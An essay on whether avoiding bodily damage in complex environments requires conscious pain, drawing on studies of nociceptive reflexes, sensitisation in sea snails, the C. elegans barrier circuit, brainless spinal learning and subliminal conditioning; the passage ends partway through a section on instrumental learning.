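# Does avoiding damage in a complex environment require conscious pain?

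## What does it mean to say that avoiding damage requires consciousness?

The capacity to sense harmful stimuli is one of the most primitive that animals have. Allen (2004) points out in *Animal Pain* that leeches and sea snails have nerve cells specialised for it, called nociceptors. People have them too, and when these cells fire, people usually feel pain. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the pain is what keeps people out of harm's way, though it seems obvious that it is. Some think that an animal facing many dangers at once could not cope without feeling how bad each one is. Others think that unfelt signals could protect it just as well. The answer matters for judging which creatures feel pain, since observers have to rely largely on behaviour.

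The hand on a hot stove is the textbook case. The hand jerks back, the story goes, before its owner feels anything, because a short nerve path through the spinal cord moves the arm while the signal is still on its way to the brain. The timings roughly bear this out. Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, analysed recordings from forty women who had received painful shocks to the sole of the foot, and found that a muscle in the lower leg responded after about 96 milliseconds on average. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the earliest response of the cerebral cortex to painful laser heat at 180 to 230 milliseconds. (A shock and a laser pulse are different stimuli, so subtracting one figure from the other does not measure anything.)

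A response in the cortex is not the same as a feeling. In *Distinct patterns of brain activity mediate perceptual and motor and autonomic responses*, Tiemann, Hohn and colleagues (2018) investigated which brain activity goes with each part of the reaction to a painful stimulus. They applied brief laser pulses to the hands of 51 people. In separate runs, the participants rated the pain, released a button as fast as they could, or sat while electrodes measured their skin's sweat response. Pain ratings depended on brain waves at around 190 and 300 milliseconds. The speed of the button release also involved an earlier wave, at around 160 milliseconds, and the sweat response involved only that earlier wave. Tiemann and colleagues conclude that feeling, moving and bodily arousal are "partially independent rather than serial processes". However, when they measured all three responses in the same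 trial, the pattern looked similar but was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for this separation is suggestive at best.

When people pull away from heat deliberately, the pain may come before the movement, not after it as in the stove story. In *Temporal relationship between perceptual and physiological events triggered by nociceptive heat stimuli* (Castellote and Valls-Solé, 2019), fifteen volunteers watched a fast clock and reported where its hand stood when they felt a burst of strong heat. On average they placed the feeling at about 340 milliseconds, and their voluntary reactions came at about 460. However, the heat took nearly 300 milliseconds to peak, and the volunteers timed when they felt it, which may have been before it hurt. Pain also comes in two waves, carried by faster and slower nerve fibres. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* (Plaghki, Decruynaere and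 colleagues, 2010) describes one man in detail. His deliberate withdrawal came about a quarter of a second after his skin reached the critical temperature when the fast fibres carried the signal, and 1.1 seconds after when the slow ones did.

If pain comes too late to make the hand jerk away, what is it for? Many philosophers treat the pain system as a damage detector. Rosenqvist objects in *Philosophy of Pain* that nociceptor activity matches felt pain rather poorly. A stimulus can stop hurting once a person learns that it is harmless, and a harmless stimulus can hurt in a situation that feels threatening. In *The Pain System is Not a Bodily Disturbance Detector*, she proposes that the pain system is a security system that prompts whatever action will keep the body safe. Her account fits the facts better, but neither account explains why detecting damage or prompting action should feel like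 anything.

### Nociception, pain and feeling

Nociception is the detection and neural processing of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to, whether or not the animal feels anything. It can raise blood pressure or trigger a withdrawal reflex, but UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* notes that a sensation of pain "is not necessarily implied". Which stimuli count as harmful depends on the animal. In Allen's example, a floor at 45 °C would hurt a barefoot human but might not hurt a desert-adapted kangaroo rat. The clearest case of nociception without pain occurs under general anaesthesia. *The Consciousness of Pain* (Sgourdou, 2022) cites the detection of nociceptive signals in anaesthetised patients.

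Felt pain is the unpleasant conscious experience that normally accompanies actual or threatened tissue damage. The standard definition comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Its notes add that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. The clause about resemblance allows for pain without injury. People with fibromyalgia or chronic migraine, for instance, hurt "in the absence of any demonstrable bodily damage", in the words of *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*.

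The 1979 definition referred to an experience "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to leave out infants and animals, who can't describe their experiences. Three philosophers whom the IASP task force consulted, Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, made the sharper complaint that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell. In work on animals, these questions constantly need separate answers. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, argue that the new wording prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage while also allowing exceptions to it. That may well trouble clinicians, but it matters less here because both sides of the present dispute take felt pain to be an experience and disagree about what the experience is needed for.

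Phenomenal consciousness is experience as such. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, and it covers the taste of sour milk as much as a toothache. Sentience is narrower, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. (A being that saw colours and minded nothing would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient.)

Valence, the positive or negative character of a state, is the most ambiguous of these terms. Raja and colleagues report that a draft of the IASP definition called pain "aversive" because "unpleasant" might suit some animals less well, but the final version went back to "unpleasant". A stimulus can count as aversive simply because animals avoid it, whereas an unpleasant one feels bad to somebody. It therefore helps to distinguish felt valence, which is part of an experience, from a value signal, which marks something as good or bad to steer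 behaviour and may or may not be part of an experience. Similarly, a damage signal is any internal state, in an animal or a machine, that carries information about actual or expected harm and affects what the system does, whether or not anyone feels it.

### Six tasks

"Avoiding damage" covers several different abilities, and measures of them can give opposite results. Allen describes experiments in which rats given a mild shock became slower, for up to ten minutes, to flick their tails away from a harmful stimulus, as if it hurt them less. Over the same period, however, their cries and other movements showed greater sensitivity.

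It helps, then, to take the tasks one at a time and to define success only by the damage avoided. A definition that also specified how the system avoids damage would settle the question in advance. Suppose a farm dog has stepped on a hot ember.

1. Withdrawing. The dog jerks its paw up. The ember is there, burning, and the response needs no information beyond that.
2. Guarding a wound. For days afterwards the dog limps and keeps its weight off the paw. The ember has gone, so some internal state has to outlast it and has to be specific to that paw.
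3. Learning a dangerous place or cue. A week later the dog keeps clear of the fire pit, or backs away at the smell of smoke. Something harmless in itself now calls up avoidance. It is a further step for the dog to learn which of its own actions prevents a burn, which psychologists call instrumental learning.
4. Adjusting to bodily state. With a bigger dog behind it, the animal runs on the burnt paw; safe in its kennel, it lies down and nurses it. The wound is the same on both occasions, but its effect on behaviour changes with everything else that is going on.
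5. Trading harm against gain. The dog crosses hot ash for a joint of meat and will not cross it for a crust. If the ash is hotter it gives up on the meat as well. Behaviour here varies by degrees with both the heat and the food, so the dog has to set the one against the other. A single scale for unlike things, a common currency, is the obvious way to do that, though perhaps not the only one.
6. Planning in a situation never met before. The barn is on fire and the door is blocked. The dog could jump from the hayloft or run through burning straw, and it has never done either. To choose well other than by luck, it has to predict what each would lead to and compare the results before it moves.

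The tasks are listed from least to most demanding, which may not be the order in which the abilities evolved. An animal with many fixed responses can seem, for a while, to be doing a more demanding task than it is. For this dispute, a complex environment is one in which the last three tasks come up all the time, with dangers and goods occurring in combinations that no fixed response fits.

### Four senses of "requires"

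Someone who says that one of these tasks requires feeling might mean any of four things.

The strongest claim is that avoiding damage in a complex environment logically requires consciousness, so a system that does it without feeling anything is as impossible as a four-sided triangle. One coherent description of such a system would refute this claim, even if nobody could ever build it.

To say that avoiding damage requires consciousness as a matter of natural necessity is to say that the actual laws of nature rule out an unfeeling system that can do the task. If so, neither evolution nor an engineer could produce such a system, even though we may be able to describe one, as we can describe a perpetual motion machine. Refuting this claim requires a real unfeeling system that does the task, or good physical grounds for thinking that one is possible.

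A claim of biological reliance is that animals, as they happen to have evolved, avoid damage by feeling pain, even if they could have evolved to do it another way. A claim of mere benefit is that an animal avoids damage faster or more reliably with feeling than without it. Even this modest claim needs evidence. Allen remarks that the advantage of conscious pain looks too obvious to need an argument, but still asks what the sensation adds to what the nociceptive system does without consciousness.

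These claims cannot simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. If consciousness is naturally necessary for avoiding damage, then nothing manages the task without feeling, but it doesn't follow that the feeling helps. Epiphenomenalists hold that experience is a by-product of brain activity and causes nothing. Even if they are right, experience might still occur in every system capable of planning.

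Evidence that people use conscious perception to avoid damage does not show that they need it. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that detects harmful heat. In one test, the wearers perceived a warning and opened the hand themselves by tensing a muscle, which took a median of 1.32 seconds. In the other, an artificial withdrawal reflex opened the hand in 0.75 seconds, without waiting for the wearer to decide anything. The first test supports the claim that the wearers escape the heat through conscious perception, but not the stronger claim that they could not escape without it. If a simple controller in a prosthesis feels nothing, which few people would dispute, the reflex shows that consciousness is not naturally necessary for withdrawing from heat. This result has no bearing on the dog in the burning barn, so a claim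 that avoiding damage requires consciousness has to specify the task as well as the sense of "requires".

What we can infer about pain in other creatures depends on which claim is true. The usual argument for pain in animals is that they resemble people in behaviour and nerves, so they probably resemble them in feeling. Allen finds such arguments weak without a theory connecting these similarities to conscious pain, since a critic can always point to a difference instead. Natural necessity would supply that connection. If planning around injury were impossible without feeling, then any crab or robot that did it would feel something. Biological reliance would support a more cautious inference, from people to animals whose nervous systems work in a similar way, but not to robots. We could infer very little about any particular creature from mere benefit, since it might avoid damage without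 feeling.

### Two rival positions

On the first view, complexity makes feeling necessary. Reflexes are enough for a simple organism that meets few dangers, each with one right response. As dangers and opportunities multiply, their combinations become too numerous for any set of fixed rules to cover. The animal then has to judge how good or bad each prospect is for it overall, on one scale, and felt valence is that judgement. The biologists Keith Farnsworth and Robert Elwood defend a view of this type, in which an animal chooses among actions by evaluating their predicted outcomes. Everyday human pain seems to fit this view. People decide, often in retrospect, whether a reward was worth the pain of getting it, and Allen observes that these decisions affect what they do later.

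The rival view accepts nearly all of this about the tasks but denies that any of it has to be felt. To weigh a burn against a meal, a system needs a damage signal, a signal for the value of food and a way to compare them. To plan, it needs a model that predicts those signals for actions it has not yet taken. The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar claim about learning to avoid harm. According to Allen, Carruthers holds that an animal need only tell damaging stimuli from harmless ones such as tickles, and need not be conscious of pain. A defender of this position can grant that dogs and people feel pain, and even that the feeling is useful to them, but still hold that another system could manage the same tasks with unfelt signals. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is defined by what it does, may reply that signals which did all of that would thereby be felt.

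## How far do reflexes and context-dependent signals go?

Both views allow that a reflex can protect an animal that feels nothing. They disagree about harder tasks, so it matters that a nervous system can do a good deal with reflexes alone, or with damage signals whose effect depends on factors such as hunger and earlier injury. Much of the evidence comes from a sea snail and a worm about a millimetre long.

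### From nociceptor to muscle

When the dog steps on the ember, the heat opens channels in bare nerve endings in its paw. Fast Aδ fibres, which have an insulating sheath, and slower C fibres, which have none, carry the signal onward, according to *Planarian nociception*, an article on flatworms. In the spinal cord, the fibres excite interneurons, cells that link neurons, and these excite the motor neurons that make the leg bend. Other interneurons relax the muscles that would straighten it.

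The sea snail *Aplysia* has an even simpler arrangement, in which nociceptors connect directly to motor neurons. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (Walters, 2018) reviews decades of work on these cells. Their endings lie in the muscle under the skin, so they respond to a sharp pinch but not a light brush, and they do not fire when nothing harmful is happening. A strong pinch makes the snail pull in the affected part, squirt ink towards the attacker and crawl away, while its nervous system suppresses competing responses. Leeches, fish, frogs, chickens and monkeys have nociceptors with much the same properties.

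Withdrawal doesn't require nerves. *Evolution of acid nociception* notes that sponges, which have no nervous system, contract in turbulent water. In *Why it hurts*, Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) give the example of the single-celled *Stentor*, which pulls back from a harmful stimulus and then guards itself. They doubt that *Stentor* feels anything, though they argue that animals with freer choices do need pain.

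### After the injury

Injury lowers the threshold for withdrawal, so the dog pulls back a burnt paw sooner than a healthy one. With this sensitisation, a touch that used to have no effect triggers withdrawal, and a harmful stimulus triggers a stronger response than before.

In the sea snail *Aplysia*, a shock to one part of the body makes the animal withdraw more strongly when something touches another part. Walters reports that this effect lasts for hours after a single shock, and for days or weeks after several shocks spread over hours or days. The effect is much stronger and lasts longer at the injured spot. One to three weeks after researchers cut into a snail's tail or shocked it strongly, the nociceptors serving the area next to the damage still responded to gentler pressure than normal, but those serving distant areas had not changed. Nearby nerve endings also seemed to have grown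 into the damaged region. Lobster attacks staged in the laboratory sensitise the snails too, so electric shock isn't the only cause.

Some of the mechanism works outside the animal. During a shock, the snail's nervous system releases serotonin, which strengthens the connections from nociceptors to motor neurons. When researchers grew both kinds of neuron together in a dish and applied serotonin repeatedly, the connections stayed stronger for a day or two, and sometimes longer. A living snail might feel something during a shock, but the neurons in the dish presumably felt nothing, so the connections can evidently change without feeling.

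Long-lasting sensitisation seems to help injured animals survive. Injured squid react more readily to touch and especially to visual stimuli. When experimenters used an anaesthetic to block the squid's nociceptors during the injury, more of them later died in encounters with predatory fish. According to Farnsworth and Elwood, the squid given no anaesthetic survived at almost twice the rate. Walters calls this the first demonstration in any animal that nociceptive sensitisation is adaptive. The experiment doesn't show that felt pain is adaptive, because blocking the nociceptors would remove any pain along with the sensitisation.

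*The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, a study of prawns, makes a common distinction between reflexes, which stop damage in the short term, and pain, which gives long-term protection by changing behaviour so that the animal avoids further harm and recovers. Sensitisation complicates this distinction because it changes behaviour for weeks by altering the reflex itself.

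### Four reactive controllers

An animal with several reflexes needs some way of combining them. Farnsworth and Elwood describe four controllers that do this without predicting anything. Like a thermostat, all four respond to how far a sensor's reading departs from a set point. If the set point for skin temperature were 40 °C and the skin reached 43 °C, the error would be three degrees, and the animal would act if that exceeded a threshold.

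In the simplest controller, each sensor triggers its own action independently of the others. This works as long as dangers come one at a time. But suppose heat in front makes an animal back away and a pinch from behind makes it move forward. If both happen at once, its muscles receive both commands and it may not move.

Letting one channel inhibit another removes the deadlock. For example, a large error in the heat channel can raise the set point of the pinch channel, so the animal backs away from the heat and tolerates the pinch. But the priority is built in, so if the wiring favours heat, the animal may retreat from a hot stone into a predator's jaws.

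Another controller adds the errors together and uses the total to trigger a single action, such as escape. This helps when the signs of danger are weak. A faint shadow, a slight vibration and a trace of scent might each fall below the threshold but exceed it together. Even bacteria have roughly similar systems, which switch them between swimming and tumbling. But the total doesn't show which danger is present, so summing works only when the same response is right for all of them.

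More sensors and actions create more possible conflicts. In a hypothetical system, twenty sensors that are each either on or off can be in just over a million combinations, far too many to give each its own rule. Linking each of twenty channels to every other would take 380 connections. Farnsworth and Elwood's most elaborate controller instead sums all the errors into a general arousal signal, which shifts the threshold of every action. Connecting twenty channels to and from a shared signal takes only 40 connections.

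A general arousal signal can make an injured animal readier to flee and less ready to feed, all at once. However, it is a single number. An animal that is hot and well fed may have the same total as one that is cool and starving, although they ought to do different things. So arousal is better at setting how readily the animal acts than at picking the right action. (Farnsworth and Elwood's version keeps some direct links between channels as well.)

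Thresholds in such systems can shift with repeated stimulation, so a reactive animal can become sensitised or get used to something harmless. Farnsworth and Elwood accept that such an animal has no use for pain, however complicated its rules. They think reactive control fails when the animal has to find the best of many possible actions in unfamiliar conditions. Without prediction, the animal would have to try each action in turn to see how it turned out, which would be slow and sometimes fatal.

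### A worm at a barrier

Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm lives in rotting matter, where food and danger are often close together. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) discuss experiments in which a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose separates the worm from diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. Worms cross more readily if the odour is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they haven't eaten for a few hours. On the surface, this is a motivational trade-off.

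Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues worked out much of the circuit behind it in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans* (2016). They applied a ring of fructose solution, one centimetre across, to a plate of agar, put ten worms inside and counted how many had left after fifteen minutes. The solution was strong enough to draw water out of the worms, which can kill them. With a 2 M solution (two moles per litre), about 30% of well-fed worms left the ring, since worms tend to wander. With drops of diacetyl outside, 80% left. Worms without the diacetyl receptor showed no such increase. At 3 M, almost none of the fed worms left, despite the odour. After an hour without food, about half of them did, and after five hours, even more did.

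Two neurons called AWA detect the odour, and two called ASH detect the fructose barrier. Acting through other cells, AWA inhibits a pair called RIM, while ASH excites it. Activity in RIM makes the worm more likely to back up and turn round. RIM also releases a chemical called tyramine, which spreads to ASH without a direct connection between them and makes ASH more sensitive to the barrier. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, which makes RIM release more tyramine. Hunger weakens this loop by inhibiting RIM, so the same concentration of fructose has less effect on the worm's movements.

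Ghosh and colleagues tested the loop by interfering with it at several points. Fed worms that couldn't make tyramine, or whose ASH neurons lacked the receptor for it, readily crossed the 3 M ring to reach the odour. When the experimenters added tyramine to the plate, worms that had gone an hour without food stayed inside the ring, as fed worms do. When they silenced RIM, about half the worms left, whether they were fed or had gone an hour without food. It is hard to see what else could explain all of these results.

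A simple inequality captures the logic. If T is the strength of the barrier and O the strength of the odour, the worm retreats when

$$wT - vO > \theta$$

Here w and v are the weights of the two signals and θ is the threshold. Tyramine raises w, and hunger lowers it. For illustration only, suppose T is the concentration of the barrier, O is 2 when the odour is present and 0 when it is absent, v is 1, and θ is 2. Let w be 1.5 in a fed worm and 1 in a worm that has gone without food for an hour.

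| Worm | Barrier | Odour | wT − vO | The sum implies | What the real worms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2 M | absent | 3 | retreat | about 30% left |
| Fed | 2 M | present | 1 | cross | about 80% left |
| Fed | 3 M | present | 2.5 | retreat | almost none left |
| Hungry | 3 M | present | 1 | cross | about half left |

Real worms don't follow the inequality exactly, partly because RIM's activity fluctuates at random, so a worm may cross on one approach and turn back on the next. The inequality also leaves out time. Ghosh and colleagues built a computer simulation with just AWA, ASH, RIM and two motor neurons, and found that it reproduced the worms' behaviour only if tyramine built up and decayed over minutes. They suggest that this slow signal acts as a kind of memory of recent danger. They had adjusted the simulation by hand to match fed worms, so that match is weak evidence that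 the simulation is right. When they then inhibited RIM to mimic hunger and changed nothing else, the simulated worms crossed more often, in roughly the same pattern as real hungry worms.

The tyramine loop accounts for the effect of the first hour of hunger, but by the fifth hour worms without the tyramine receptor also cross more often, so hunger must also act by another route. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) found one using a barrier of glycerol, in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*. After six hours without food, ASH responded less to the glycerol and AWA responded more to the odour. A pair of serotonin-releasing neurons called ADF also began to make a diacetyl receptor. The serotonin they released in response to the odour drew the worms towards it despite the barrier.

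Hungry worms with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in their gut, however, crossed about as rarely as fed worms. The infection made ADF even more sensitive to the odour, so it released more serotonin, and this larger release suppressed the attraction that a moderate release had promoted. Infection did not change how often fed worms crossed. The worm's tolerance of danger thus depends on how hunger and gut infection combine.

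### Does the worm feel anything?

Some authors conclude that an animal can make trade-offs without feeling anything, since even a simple worm can make them. But the results could equally mean that the worm feels something. Brown and Birch mention an experiment in which, after an electric shock, worms sped up and ignored food for a while. The researchers who ran it suggested that this might be "a form of emotion, akin to fear".

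Brown and Birch warn against simply assuming that worms feel nothing. If worms feel nothing, then feeling isn't needed for the trade-offs they make, but anyone who thinks worms may feel will reject that premise. Brown and Birch therefore look for independent support for it in the mechanism behind the trade-offs.

In this circuit, one or two pairs of neurons detect each stimulus, and in some cases two sensory neurons and one interneuron are enough for the decision. Brown and Birch concede that the number of neurons isn't decisive, since even a single neuron can have complex internal workings. But they argue that a very simple circuit diagram explains the behaviour without appeal to such workings. A full wiring diagram of a human choice, if anyone had one, wouldn't include feeling either, yet people do feel. The argument therefore depends on the circuit's simplicity, and nobody knows how simple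 a system can be and still feel.

The worm also shows no sign of a model of the world or of itself. Diacetyl attracts it directly, and nothing suggests that it distinguishes the odour from the food it normally signals. Hunger strengthens some signals and weakens others, apparently without contributing to any overall representation of the worm's condition. Crabs and bees, by contrast, seem to weigh injury against things they remember or have learned about. The worm's apparent lack of such a model is a better reason to doubt that it feels pain than its neuron count, at least for anyone who thinks that pain involves representing one's own body as damaged or in danger.

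Apart from a few actions such as swallowing, the worm can only go forward, slow down, reverse or turn, and its learning appears to be limited too. Brown and Birch add that worms may be capable of some spatial learning, which would weaken the case that they feel nothing. Both authors lean towards the view that worms don't feel, without ruling out that they do, and this seems about right.

The simulation lets us set aside the question of whether worms feel. It weighs odour against danger much as a worm does, and hardly anyone would say it has feelings. The program itself avoids no damage, since simulated fructose can't harm a simulated worm, but the same few equations could steer a small robot around a real hazard. So even if worms do feel, feeling is probably not naturally necessary for a trade-off this simple.

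### Which of the six tasks does this cover?

A reflex is enough for withdrawal. Sensitisation at the injured site lasts for weeks, long enough for an animal to guard a wound. A limping dog has to shift its weight at every step, which is more elaborate than anything a snail does, but a continuing damage signal from the paw could plausibly drive it.

Reflexes and context-dependent signals only partly explain how animals learn about dangerous places and cues. Sensitisation makes a snail warier of being touched, but that is different from learning to avoid the place where the lobster was. Worms can learn about dangerous cues. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* notes that they normally prefer the smell of *P. aeruginosa* to that of a harmless bacterium, but tend to avoid it after training with the pathogen. Neither sensitisation nor the barrier circuit explains how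 an animal learns which of its own actions prevents harm, though even isolated spinal cords seem capable of something like this learning.

The worm adjusts to its bodily state when hunger or infection changes its response to the barrier. However, each of these influences has its own chemical pathway, which had to evolve. Such pathways work for conditions that have recurred over many generations, such as an empty gut, but less well for new ones.

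The same limit applies to weighing harm against gain. A worm can weigh the harm of a barrier against the appeal of an odour because it inherits a circuit that combines the two signals, with weights that suit its usual surroundings. The dog could decide about the hot ash in the same way if it already had a signal for the value of the meat.

None of these mechanisms can plan. In the burning barn, heat from the straw is already reaching the dog's nociceptors, but a jump from the hayloft will not excite them until the dog lands. If the dog only added up its current nociceptor signals, it would jump no matter how high the loft was.

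## Can damage avoidance be learned without awareness?

A dog that burns its paw in a fire pit may learn to keep away from it. One way to find out whether such learning requires pain is to test whether a subject that feels nothing can also learn to avoid harm. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) apply this idea to the dispute over whether fish feel pain. They argue that if a subject that presumably feels nothing can do a task, the task does not require feeling, so we cannot tell whether a fish is in pain by watching it do the task. They call such behaviour a "red herring".

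The method can refute the claim that feeling is naturally necessary for a particular task, provided that the subjects really lack feeling. It doesn't show that fish feel nothing, since a fish might do through feeling what another system does without it. Mason and Lavery themselves treat fish as sentient, as a precaution.

Mason and Lavery use four groups of subjects, and each rests on its own assumption.

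- Plants and single-celled organisms have no nervous system, and Mason and Lavery assume that consciousness requires one.
- Spinal cords cut off from the brain still move the legs below the cut. The assumption is that an animal with a brain needs that brain in order to feel.
- Decerebrate mammals and birds have lost the cerebrum, including the cortex, and usually the thalamus too, but keep the lower parts of the brain. Mason and Lavery assume that mammals and birds can't feel without a cerebrum, though animals that never evolved one perhaps can.
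- Unaware people may be asleep, under anaesthesia or looking at a picture that vanishes too quickly for them to see it. Others have brain damage that stops them from consciously seeing or feeling certain stimuli. The main evidence that they are unaware is that they say so.

Even plants rule out some popular signs of pain. The leaves of the sensitive mimosa fold up when something touches them, and they react less to a lit match after someone sprays them with the anaesthetic lidocaine. So if a painkiller reduces an animal's reaction to injury, that alone doesn't show that the animal was in pain. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, can apparently learn to jerk backwards at a vibration that has come before electric shocks. (A report that pea seedlings can learn something similar about light did not replicate.)

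### Legs that learn without a brain

The best-known experiments on learning without a brain began with insects. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (1962), Horridge describes suspending headless cockroaches and locusts so that one leg received repeated shocks while the foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insects held the leg up for longer and longer and so received fewer shocks. Horridge wired each insect to a partner, called a yoked control, that received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever the position of its own leg. Comparing the two helps to show whether the shocks alone change the behaviour or whether their dependence on leg position matters.

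After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge reconnected each pair so that each insect controlled its own shocks. The insects that had been in control from the start now received fewer shocks than their partners. He found similar results when he trained one leg and tested another.

The psychologist Russell Church objected that yoked pairs can differ even if neither animal learns anything. For example, two mechanical legs might sink at varying speeds towards a dish of salt water and jerk upwards when shocked. If the controlling leg touches the water first, both legs are shocked and jump. If the yoked leg touches first, it stays in the water until the controlling leg arrives and triggers the shock. The yoked leg will therefore spend more time in the water, and an experimenter who compared only the times would wrongly conclude that the controlling leg had learned to stay out.

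Horridge's retest avoids this problem because each insect controlled its own shocks, but *What does the headless cockroach remember?* (Willner, 1978) found another. Willner trained headless cockroaches for six minutes and retested them at intervals of up to three hours. For the first half hour they took fewer shocks than they had in training, but this could reflect leg position rather than memory. A trained leg sank back to its resting position slowly, and the task is easier when the leg is already raised. Once Willner allowed for the leg's position at the start of the retest, the interval made no significant difference.

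Willner also succeeded in training headless cockroaches to lower a leg instead of lifting it. Longer shocks worked better, but they also pushed the leg down by themselves, so a reflex may explain part of the result. When he trained the cockroaches again 15 minutes later, they did no better than the first time. The training did have a shorter-lived effect. Cockroaches that had to switch straight from lowering to lifting took 128 shocks on average, while those that rested for 15 minutes in between took only 68, presumably because the old response no longer interfered. Willner thought it safest to keep an open mind about whether the headless cockroach learns at all.

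The evidence from rats is better. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, shocked one hind leg of rats with severed spinal cords whenever the leg was extended, and gave yoked rats the same shocks regardless of position. In a later review, Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, explain how this work answers Church. The researchers measured how long the rat kept its leg up each time it lifted it. For each minute of training, they calculated

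$$\text{average lift} = \frac{60 - \text{seconds in the salt water}}{\text{number of lifts} + 1}$$

Suppose a rat's foot spends 12 seconds of the first minute in the water and the rat lifts it 23 times. The average lift is 48/24, or two seconds. If the foot spends four seconds of a later minute in the water and the rat lifts it seven times, the average is 56/8, or seven seconds. Church's mechanical legs wouldn't improve like this. If anything, the controlling leg would have shorter lifts than its partner, because it jumps more often.

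Over 30 minutes, the rats that controlled the shocks kept the leg up for longer and longer, and the yoked rats did not. The researchers then gave all the rats control. The rats that had controlled the shocks before learned faster than rats that had never received shocks, so they had retained some of their training. The yoked rats failed to learn, although they lifted their legs more often than any of the others. Later experiments showed that six minutes of uncontrollable shock could block this learning for up to two days.

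The rats learned nothing if the shock began a tenth of a second after the foot touched the water, but a similar delay in ending the shock had no effect. Grau and colleagues suggest that signals about the angle of the leg come to predict the shock. As the leg sinks, these signals make it flex again before the foot reaches the water.

RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes how researchers have since traced some of the circuit in mice. The mice's spinal cords learned within ten minutes to keep a hind leg raised, while those of control mice that received the same shocks did not. A day later the legs still tended to stay up. Disabling one group of neurons near the top of the cord prevented the learning. Silencing another group near the bottom the day after training made the mice behave as if they had never learned. RIKEN writes that the cord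 associates an "unpleasant feeling" with the leg's position, but the experiment shows only that it associates the shock with that position.

This is instrumental learning in the sense that matters for the third of the six tasks, because the behaviour changes in response to the relation between the rat's own movement and the shock. But it is very limited. Grau and colleagues point out that the cord can only modify a reflex it already has. An experimenter can't pick any movement and train it with any reward or punishment, as one can teach an intact rat to press a lever. Grau and colleagues, like Mason and Lavery, reserve the term "operant learning" for learning this flexible, and nobody has shown it in a severed spinal cord.

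### Learning without a forebrain

The severed cord can also undergo Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* describes experiments in which a weak stimulus to one leg nerve came just before a strong stimulus to another. After these pairings, the weak stimulus made the leg flex more strongly than in animals that had received the two stimuli unpaired. When the strong stimulus came first, the animals did not learn.

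Decerebrate animals can do more. Mason and Lavery cite an experiment in which cats with no midbrain or forebrain slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new arrangement. In other experiments, decerebrate animals learned from the results of their actions. Rats placed head-down on a slope normally turn to face uphill, but decerebrate rats learned to suppress this movement when it brought a shock to the tail. Decerebrate pigeons learned to peck a key for food, and to adjust their pecking to a light that signalled whether food was available.

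These animals can also look as if they are in pain. A decerebrate rat may cry out, turn towards an injury, lick it and try to escape. But when the harmful stimulus stops, it goes back to grooming as if nothing had happened, whereas an intact rat keeps still or goes on licking the wound, and avoids the experimenter. In rats, sensitisation in the spinal cord evidently isn't enough for the kind of guarding the limping dog shows. That guarding seems to need the forebrain, but we don't yet know from this whether it needs conscious pain.

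Flexible operant learning is harder to find. Decorticate rats, which had lost the cortex but kept the thalamus and other structures, could learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, but decerebrate rats could not. Decerebrate animals generally fail at this kind of learning. Duck embryos are one possible exception, since they learned to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, but this may have been a modified reflex like that of the spinal rats.

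### Cues that people do not see

People can learn to associate a picture with a shock without noticing the picture, though the shock itself still hurts. Experimenters flash the picture and immediately cover it with another, so that the viewer sees only the second. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex but respond to objects they say they cannot see, can also learn the association. The learned response is usually automatic, such as sweating.

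Many researchers used to think that learning required awareness when there was a gap between the cue and the shock. In ordinary Pavlovian conditioning, the cue is still present when the shock arrives, but in trace conditioning it has ended, so the nervous system has to retain some trace of it. These researchers thought people bridge the gap by understanding that the cue predicts the shock, which they could hardly do without being aware of both.

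Mason and Lavery collect much evidence against the idea that trace conditioning requires awareness. Experimenters have reported trace conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs, in sleeping people and with cues too faint or brief for people to notice. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex learned to connect a cue in the blind part of their visual field with a later drink of juice. The trace can also be simple, since in the worm a slowly decaying chemical seems to preserve the effect of recent danger for minutes. The fish researcher Victoria Braithwaite and her colleagues also concluded that trace conditioning alone does not indicate consciousness. Researchers still dispute whether a narrower ability, learning how long the gap between cue and outcome lasts, requires awareness. Birch suggests that it may, perhaps because it draws on working memory, which keeps information available for a short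 time.

The evidence on instrumental learning is more divided. In a typical experiment, a hidden picture signals whether pressing a button will win or lose money, and researchers test whether people learn when to press. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) claims to be the first demonstration that they do. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found such learning when people were attending to the place where the hidden picture appeared, but not when something briefly drew their attention elsewhere.

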